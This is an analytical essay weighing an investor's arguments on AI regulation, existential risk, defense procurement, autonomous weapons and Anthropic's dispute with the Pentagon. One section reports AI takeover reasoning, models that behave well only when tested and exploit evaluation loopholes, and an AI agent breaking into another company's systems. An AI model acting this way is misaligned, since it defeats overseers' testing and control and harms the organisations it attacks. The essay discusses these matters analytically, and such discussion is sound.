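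Harrison's description was closer to the truth in 2023. Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, and OpenAI proposed an international authority to inspect the most powerful systems. Yet Harrison and colleagues noted that OpenAI was simultaneously lobbying for weaker rules in Europe. They also cited $94 million of lobbying in one quarter by OpenAI and many other organizations, but US disclosures do not separate spending by issue, so the total is weak evidence about AI lobbying. Overall, the record shows large companies trying to shape or weaken rules much more often than jointly demanding strict ones.

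Anthropic is the main exception, and SB 53 did require much that it was already doing. But the law's $500 million threshold means that it burdens OpenAI, Google and Meta, not the startups Harrison worries about. Thompson has since made a different criticism in Stratechery, that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. This accuses Anthropic of self-righteousness but assumes that its belief is sincere.

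Rules can still hurt small firms they do not cover. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm from modified copies of their models, which is difficult once anyone can download the weights. If Meta had responded by keeping Llama closed, startups far below every threshold would have lost a free source of models. This argument is better than the one about compliance costs, but neither perspective includes it.

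Thresholds can also change. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a 2026 bill whose full licensing scheme would apply only above very high levels of revenue and AI spending. According to the first analysis he saw, the bill would not kill open source, but the regulator could move the thresholds.

### What a motive can show

A company's motive for supporting a rule does not show that the rule is bad. A law requiring sprinklers in hotels may save lives even though sprinkler manufacturers profit from it. Judging the law requires knowing how often hotels burn, how well sprinklers work and what they cost. Harrison's perspectives treat who benefits from AI rules as evidence of what the rules are for, without making a comparable assessment of them.

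The best reply is that companies' motives are evidence about how they will try to write a rule. The sprinkler manufacturer will press for a standard that only its own patented valve can meet, and legislators who know this will read the technical annex more carefully. In an AI rule, the parts that need the same care are the thresholds, the choice of auditors and the treatment of open weights. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, raised a related concern in an interview with Wiblin. He said early regulation could be carried out by bodies captured by AI interests and make it harder to build open-source alternatives. These concerns are a good reason to examine a proposal closely, but they do not settle whether it is a good one.

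The same test applies to investors, and Harrison accepts this in general. In Investing 101 he recalls an investor at another firm who insisted for years that developers did not care about security, while Harrison's then employer held shares in the security company Snyk. After Snyk's value rose from $1 billion to $7.5 billion, the investor demanded to know how his own firm had missed it. Harrison also lists the holdings of investors in the dispute over open models. Luttig's firm, Founders Fund, owned part of OpenAI, and so did Vinod Khosla, who called open models a security risk. Their opponent a16z also had a stake in OpenAI, but it had larger interests in companies that gain from openness. Harrison quotes the investor Josh Wolfe, who said that people's views on the question follow from their place on the "cap table", the list of a company's shareholders. The essay does not mention Contrary's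 own stakes in Nomic and Replit.

a16z's *policy and regulation* page shows how the test works on the other side. The firm argues that many transparency requirements would burden startups, which it calls "Little Tech", and make it harder for them to compete with larger platforms. It invests in startups, so it would profit if lawmakers agreed. Its argument could still be right, and whether it is depends on what a given requirement costs and whom it covers.

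The 2023 deep dive is more balanced about regulation than either perspective. Harrison and colleagues concede that regulation can sometimes be "an effective counterbalance to the centralization of power". They cite a White House meeting in May 2023, after which seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Hugging Face, agreed to open their systems to public evaluation. The agreement was voluntary, which makes it a modest example, but the concession means the dispute is about particular rules rather than regulation in general.

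### Safety and competition inside the companies

Harrison's most direct evidence about motive is Ilya Sutskever's admission that OpenAI kept the details of GPT-4 secret more because of competition than safety. This supports the claim that companies present commercial decisions as safety measures. But Sutskever also said that OpenAI's early openness had been a mistake because it would make no sense to open-source an extremely powerful AI. The safety concern was therefore probably more than a pretext.

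For Anthropic, the deep dive points to ideology. Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, who led two of its early funding rounds, both had strong ties to effective altruism, and Harrison and colleagues trace the company's belief in infohazards to that movement. They argue that once employees see a trade secret as an infohazard, keeping it becomes a moral duty. They nevertheless write that Anthropic "likely has good intentions", which is in tension with the 2025 perspective, where Harrison dismissed much talk of AI safety as "bluster" meant to shield incumbents.

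The two motives collided in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In *Board Dynamics Sit at the Center of Every Blowup*, Harrison (2023) judged that the board "did what it was constructed to do". It existed to protect a nonprofit mission, while Altman was pursuing a chip factory and a hardware project, and staff had reportedly warned the board of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Within days Altman was back with a new board. Harrison wrote that people with a vested interest in the company had realized that the old arrangement "wasn't what they wanted at all".

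This supports the incentive account better than anything in the two perspectives, because financial pressure overcame a board that had the legal power to resist it. But later evidence weakens the part about safety. In Investing 101, Harrison quotes a memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" to colleagues, so the board may have acted mainly because it no longer trusted its chief executive.

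### AI doomers and existential risk

Critics use the label "AI doomer" for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe, many of whom dislike it. Harrison's own remarks about them are brief. In 2023 he warned against overreacting to "AI doomerism", largely by reporting what Mozilla, Andrew Ng and others had said. He later wrote in Investing 101 that "AI doomer regulators" would be more unreasonable than worried investors. He called Altman's public warnings a "one-man Terror Tour". In the same essay he said that he was no expert and that he was less concerned with the merits of the argument than with the incentives behind it.

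Harrison quotes people whose attacks are sharper than his own. Thompson wrote of "imagined harms". In the deep dive, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face calls language models "kind of like glorified auto-completes" and says the threat from more general AI "might never happen". Amjad Masad of Replit blames hype that large companies profit from, and cites a Microsoft paper that said GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote a book on the backlash against technology, sorts "AI panic facilitators" into groups, including people who make a business of panic and companies that use it as marketing. Her scheme also includes "concerned experts".

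None of these texts answers the technical arguments for existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Harrison had asked whether AI would "eventually overpower us" in Investing 101's *I Choose Optimism*, from late 2022. He listed the question alongside climate change and the decline of democracy and chose to be hopeful, but gave no reason to think that AI would not overpower us.

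The arguments begin with how developers make these systems. Developers reward good behavior in training instead of writing an AI's goals line by line, and several different goals can produce the same behavior there. An AI with the wrong goal would still usually do better at it if it had more resources and nobody shut it down. If it could tell when people were testing it, it would have reason to behave well until the test was over. Holden Karnofsky adds on his blog, Cold Takes, that such an AI would not need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity, because it could copy itself until the copies outnumbered people.

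There is now evidence for some of these steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems the same year showed that an AI can get past another organization's defenses. "Glorified auto-completes" no longer adequately describes systems that can do this. But neither finding establishes that any model wants power, and it remains disputed whether badly behaved agents would lead to the loss of human control.

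The incentive account also doesn't explain the most committed doomers. According to Big Think, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told an interviewer that the day OpenAI launched was when he realized humanity probably would not survive. He may be wrong about that, but he is very unlikely to be trying to protect OpenAI's market share.

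## Defense technology, government and tech-industry politics

Harrison suspects large AI companies of using government to protect themselves, but in his book "The Anduril Thesis" he wants the government to buy more from Anduril, a company Contrary has a stake in. Anduril makes drones, missiles, sensors and Lattice, the software that connects them. Harrison argues that established contractors' weapons can no longer deter China, and that the United States needs companies that will develop cheap autonomous weapons at their own risk. Sourcery's write-up of a 2026 interview with Harrison names Sachin Maini as the book's co-author, though Contrary's page for the book lists only Harrison.

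### How procurement slowed down

Harrison's argument starts with a system that worked around the Second World War, when the United States had some 40% of the world's manufacturing capacity and the military was an early customer of Silicon Valley. He says the Department of Defense once accounted for 36% of the world's research and development, against less than 1% now. The Congressional Research Service gives the same 36% for 1960 but 3.7% for 2016, which is still a steep fall. The department could reasonably tell suppliers what to build when it paid for a third of the world's research, but it may not know what is possible now that it pays for only a few percent.

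Harrison blames Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961 and introduced a central planning and budgeting process. Ben Rich, who later ran Lockheed's Skunk Works design group, compared its arrival to a plague of auditors. Harrison says the process held spending down until the wars in Korea and Vietnam raised it again, but the Korean War ended in 1953, before McNamara took office. Some of the technology Harrison admires also came after McNamara. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, dates from 1969, and the first stealth aircraft flew in the 1970s. Central budgeting may well have slowed military innovation, but it did not end it. In 2024, a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing the process.

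In 1993 the deputy defense secretary, William Perry, told industry leaders at a dinner, later nicknamed the Last Supper, that shrinking budgets could not support them all, and mergers followed. Harrison says 107 major contractors became five. A 2022 Pentagon report on competition gives the starting number as 51, presumably because it defines a major contractor more narrowly. *Anduril Industries*, an April 2026 company memo by Harrison and Maini, reports that the five won $132.9 billion of the Pentagon's $445.1 billion in contracts in 2024. That is about 30%, so although they dominate large weapons programs, they do not control the whole market.

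Harrison's example of the result is the F-35 fighter, whose 1,900 suppliers are spread over 48 states, giving most of Congress a reason to protect it. He says it will cost $1.5 trillion to field. The Government Accountability Office's 2024 estimate of $1.58 trillion was close, but it covered operating and maintaining the aircraft until 2088. It excluded the cost of developing and buying them, which is more than $400 billion.

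### Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts

Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses a company's expenses and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum, and the company keeps what it saves and covers any overrun. Harrison writes that the government would rather have a $1 billion program with a 10% margin than a $100 million program with a 50% margin, even if both produce the same thing. If those are the prices, the cheaper program saves taxpayers $900 million, but the company earns $50 million instead of $100 million, and the official who approves it has to defend a 50% margin.

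In the interview, Harrison described cost-plus as paying a company 10% on top of whatever it spends, so that a $3 billion program pays far better than a $150 million one. Federal law has banned that type of contract since the Second World War. A common legal form sets the fee in dollars at the outset, based on the estimated cost, and the government then reimburses overruns but pays no additional fee on them. This weakens the bad incentive but doesn't remove it, because a company still gains from a high estimate before it signs and loses little by overspending afterwards.

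Cost-plus contracts also have a good rationale, which Harrison himself explained to Lux Capital. When the United States rearmed in the 1940s, Ford knew how to make cars but not tanks, so it could hardly have set a price in advance. Modern contractors have the same problem with new designs. Harrison and Maini report that Boeing lost $7 billion on a tanker aircraft and Northrop Grumman lost $1.6 billion on a bomber, both under fixed-price contracts. Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, thinks such companies were no longer used to working efficiently. He may be right, but these aircraft were also difficult to price in advance. Both companies now say they will turn down fixed-price contracts, which could leave the government with fewer bidders.

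Anduril reduces the problem by developing products with its own money before it has a buyer. In 2025 it spent more than 60% of its revenue on research and development. But Harrison and Maini also report an expected operating loss of $1.2 billion in 2026, on revenue of $4.3 billion. Investors are covering that loss, so it is too early to say whether Anduril can sell at low fixed prices and make a profit.

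### Cheap drones and expensive missiles

Slow procurement is a bigger problem now that the weapons it produces are less suited to war. Harrison says the American arsenal rests on "day one framing", the idea that overwhelming force will end a war almost immediately. Russia expected a quick victory in Ukraine and was still fighting four years later. In a long war, the side that can cheaply replace its weapons has an advantage.

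Harrison's clearest illustration is a $4.5 million American missile fired at a $50,000 Iranian drone, a cost ratio of 90 to 1. In the memo, the drone costs $20,000 and the missiles over $1 million each, a ratio of more than 50 to 1. Neither ratio includes the value of what the missile protects, and $4.5 million is a good price for saving a crowded barracks. The cost becomes a serious problem when there are many drones. A thousand of the drones in Harrison's example would cost $50 million, and stopping them all with one missile each would cost $4.5 billion. The missiles would also take years to replace.

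Ukraine has interceptors that cost $1,000 to $2,000, far less than the drones they destroy. Anduril's products are not always that cheap. In October 2024 the Defense Department agreed to pay $250 million for 500 of its Roadrunner interceptors and access to Pulsar, its electronic warfare system. Each Roadrunner could therefore cost as much as $500,000, ten times the price of Harrison's drone, although one that finds no target can land and fly again.

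Harrison's other main example is Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia and attacked air bases. He writes that $1 million worth of drones "autonomously" did $7 billion of damage and wiped out a third of Russia's long-range bombers. The $7 billion and the one-third both come from Ukraine's security service, which referred to aircraft that were hit, not necessarily destroyed. American officials told Reuters that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Ukrainian operators flew the drones remotely, with software to help if the signal failed. Destroying ten aircraft would still be an extraordinary return on $1 million, so the operation supports the case for cheap weapons, but it is weaker evidence for autonomous ones.

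### China and deterrence

China could make such weapons in larger numbers. Harrison and Maini put its shipbuilding capacity at 200 times that of the United States. A 2023 US Navy intelligence estimate put it at 232 times, though most of that capacity builds merchant ships. Harrison and Maini also write that 78% of American weapons systems depend to some extent on Chinese supply chains.

Harrison overstates the case when he claims that the United States has lost basically every war game against China since 2015. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, and American forces used up their long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week.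 So there is much stronger evidence that the United States is short of munitions than that it would certainly lose.

Harrison's remedy is deterrence. He quotes a character in the novel *2034* who observes that wars involve a miscalculation because both sides must believe they can win. If Taiwan had enough cheap missiles and drones to become what Anduril's co-founder Palmer Luckey calls a "prickly porcupine", China's leaders should find it harder to believe in an easy victory. Harrison calls pacifism "a privilege of the protected" and has little patience with people who object to weapons in principle.

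The quotation from *2034* also points to a weakness in deterrence through autonomous weapons. China can count aircraft carriers by satellite, but it can't easily judge how well a drone swarm will work when someone jams its signals, so each side could overrate its own software. China could also see a large American stockpile near Taiwan as preparation for an attack and build more weapons in response. Neither problem is a reason to leave Taiwan undefended. But deterrence through these weapons needs credible demonstrations and some communication between the two militaries, and Harrison mainly discusses producing them.

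### The defense of autonomous weapons

Harrison uses his opponents' term, "killer robots", and replies that such weapons have existed for decades. The Aegis missile defense system on American warships can fire without waiting for a person, because an incoming missile may leave no time. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the humanitarian law of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and for limits on the targets, duration and area of the rest. Aegis can meet those limits when it shoots at missiles over open water, but it is a poor precedent for a drone looking for fighters in a city, which cannot meet them. Defensive systems also make mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing all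 three men aboard.

Harrison says that whoever turns a weapon on is responsible for what it does. But in *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argue that a court would struggle to convict commanders for attacks they neither intended nor could foresee. Deploying a weapon one does not understand is arguably reckless, but courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and few states are eager to prosecute their own officers.

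The memo describes a more modest aim, in which people designate the targets and software does the work up to pulling the trigger. Yet Harrison also admires vehicles that can "fly solo still sticking to their mission" when jamming cuts their connection. If such a vehicle is armed, a person may make the last decision long before the strike, and civilians may have arrived in the meantime.

Harrison argues that refusing a better weapon also has victims. He writes that self-driving cars could save more than 40,000 lives a year, and that it would not be moral to keep them off the road because they might sometimes kill someone. He borrows Luckey's question of what is virtuous about a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a Russian tank. But telling a bus from a tank is easier than meeting the law's other requirements, which are to spare people who are wounded or surrendering and to judge whether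 the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. An enemy will also try to deceive a weapon, which other drivers rarely do to a car. Harrison's argument would be strong if a weapon made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers under those conditions, but he cites no measurements of any weapon that does.

By the middle of 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force. A United Nations expert group in Geneva was due to report on possible rules to a review conference that November. The group works by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement. In November 2025, a General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 to press for progress, with the United States and Russia among those against.

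### Anthropic's limits on military use

Harrison writes that Anduril's job is to educate the government about what is possible, not to "dictate to the government what they can and can't do with their technology". He names Anthropic in brackets as a company that does the opposite, without elaborating.

In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million from the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War that September. In January 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to seek contracts that permitted any lawful use of AI. Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It continued to refuse, and on February 27, about an hour before the department's deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a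 supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could exploit. Anthropic sued in March, and that month a federal judge in California suspended the measures as probable retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

The department argued that existing law already governs surveillance and weapons, and that commanders answerable to elected leaders should make decisions within it. It did not want a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation, and it said it had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic refused. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that current AI was too unreliable to run weapons without human involvement. He also argued that AI could combine scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of any citizen's life, which the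 law had not anticipated. But he accepted partly autonomous weapons, thought fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary, and offered to help research their reliability. On weapons, he and the department disagreed mainly about who should decide when the technology is ready.

Harrison is right that voters did not choose Amodei and cannot remove him. But refusing certain terms does not give a company control of policy, because the government can buy elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the same day as Trump's order. "Dictate" would be a fair word if Anthropic were the only possible supplier. Open-weight models make that less likely, since the department can run one on its own computers without anyone's permission. The openness Harrison argues for would therefore weaken a supplier's veto, including one that protects citizens from surveillance.

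### Techno-optimism and the tech right

Harrison adopts a form of techno-optimism. In a 2022 Investing 101 essay, he chose to be hopeful but added that "Optimism requires responsibility" and complained that most venture capital maintains the status quo. He also wrote that the American military had committed "meaningful atrocities" while opposing much worse forces. Investing 101's *Having a Conversation With Yourself* (2024), a review of his writing that year, includes "Beware The Profit Motive" as a recurring theme. These views are more critical of business than the belief that markets and technology will solve most problems if governments stay out of the way.

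Harrison's essay *Anxiously Engaged in a Good Cause*, published in Arena and later in his newsletter, gives the religious background. Harrison belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and he traces Utah's technology companies back to the pioneers who settled the state. The title comes from a revelation that Joseph Smith, the church's founder, wrote down in 1831. Harrison presents industry as a spiritual duty and describes how settlers pooled their output and buying power in a cooperative store in 1868. He ends by calling the utopia that believers must build on earth as much a "techno-utopia" as a spiritual one. The essay takes no position on AI policy or party politics.

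The "tech right" is a loose name for technology founders and investors who support Trump or a nationalist conservatism. In these texts, Harrison neither embraces nor criticizes it as a movement. He admires Luckey and used Vance's speech to criticize AI incumbents, but in 2022 he listed climate change and the decline of democracy among the world's great problems and wrote that faith is different from belonging to a political group.

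Harrison is easier to place on particular policies. He told Lux Capital in 2025 that there was a risk of conflict with China within five years, and that the government should offer "massive incentives" to bring chip design work to Intel's factories. He is thus willing to have the state intervene in industry. He blamed Intel's decline partly on share buybacks and on executives who put finance before engineering. On NATO, he writes that Trump's threats to leave have pushed allies to take more responsibility for their own defense. The members did agree in June 2025 to a spending target of 5% of national income by 2035, though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had been raising European budgets since 2022. On Harrison's own theory, the threats also weaken deterrence, because an alliance deters an attack only if the attacker expects its members to fight.

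Harrison's views on propaganda are harder to reconcile. He thinks America is bad at it, and describes Anduril approvingly as "as much a propaganda engine as it is a product engine". Yet he told Lux Capital that his greatest fear was a public so easy to manipulate that it could not rally in a crisis. He might answer that persuasion is acceptable when the story is true, and the 2024 review says that even the greatest story "doesn't change facts". That answer would depend on the accuracy of Anduril's story, and several of the figures above are wrong or come from an interested party.

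### Lobbying and the American lead

Harrison praises Anduril for treating "Policy-as-a-Product" and says that it had more lobbyists than engineers in its early days, but he sees AI companies' lobbying for safety rules as self-protection. These judgments are consistent if he is judging lobbying by whether it opens or closes a market. Anduril was a newcomer trying to sell to a customer that favored established suppliers, and Luckey describes its aim as "legal enforcement of meritocracy". Several of its founders had worked at Palantir, a data company that had to sue the Army in 2016 to make it properly consider commercial software. Harrison and Maini report that Anduril spent $1.8 million on lobbying in 2024, while the established contractors together had spent $2.5 billion over two decades, or about $125 million a year.

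That defense gets weaker as Anduril grows. In March 2026 it was raising money at a valuation of $60 billion, about three-quarters of Northrop Grumman's $81.7 billion. Anduril also profits from the policies it recommends, and Harrison distrusts the AI companies for doing the same. A fair test would be whether Anduril supports purchasing rules that help the next startup compete with it.

The other tension concerns China. In the 2023 deep dive, Harrison and his co-authors wanted AI to reach people everywhere. He now wants the United States to lead, and compares lacking leading AI to negotiating over nuclear arms without having any. The two aims are compatible if general-purpose models are open to all while the United States keeps its advantage in chips, factories and weapons. A student in Lagos or Chengdu could then use the same model as one in Boston, but downloading it would not give anyone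 the factories needed to build missiles.

Harrison's description of China makes that separation difficult. He warns that its policy of military-civil fusion gives the armed forces the best of whatever commercial companies develop. The armed forces can also download American open models, and in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama for military use. Harrison also told Lux Capital that AI differs from oil because better AI helps to produce better AI. If so, releasing the strongest models openly would give away part of the American lead. By the end of 2024 he was writing in Investing 101 that there are "merits to both open and closed AI", which allows for keeping some models closed, but he has not said which.
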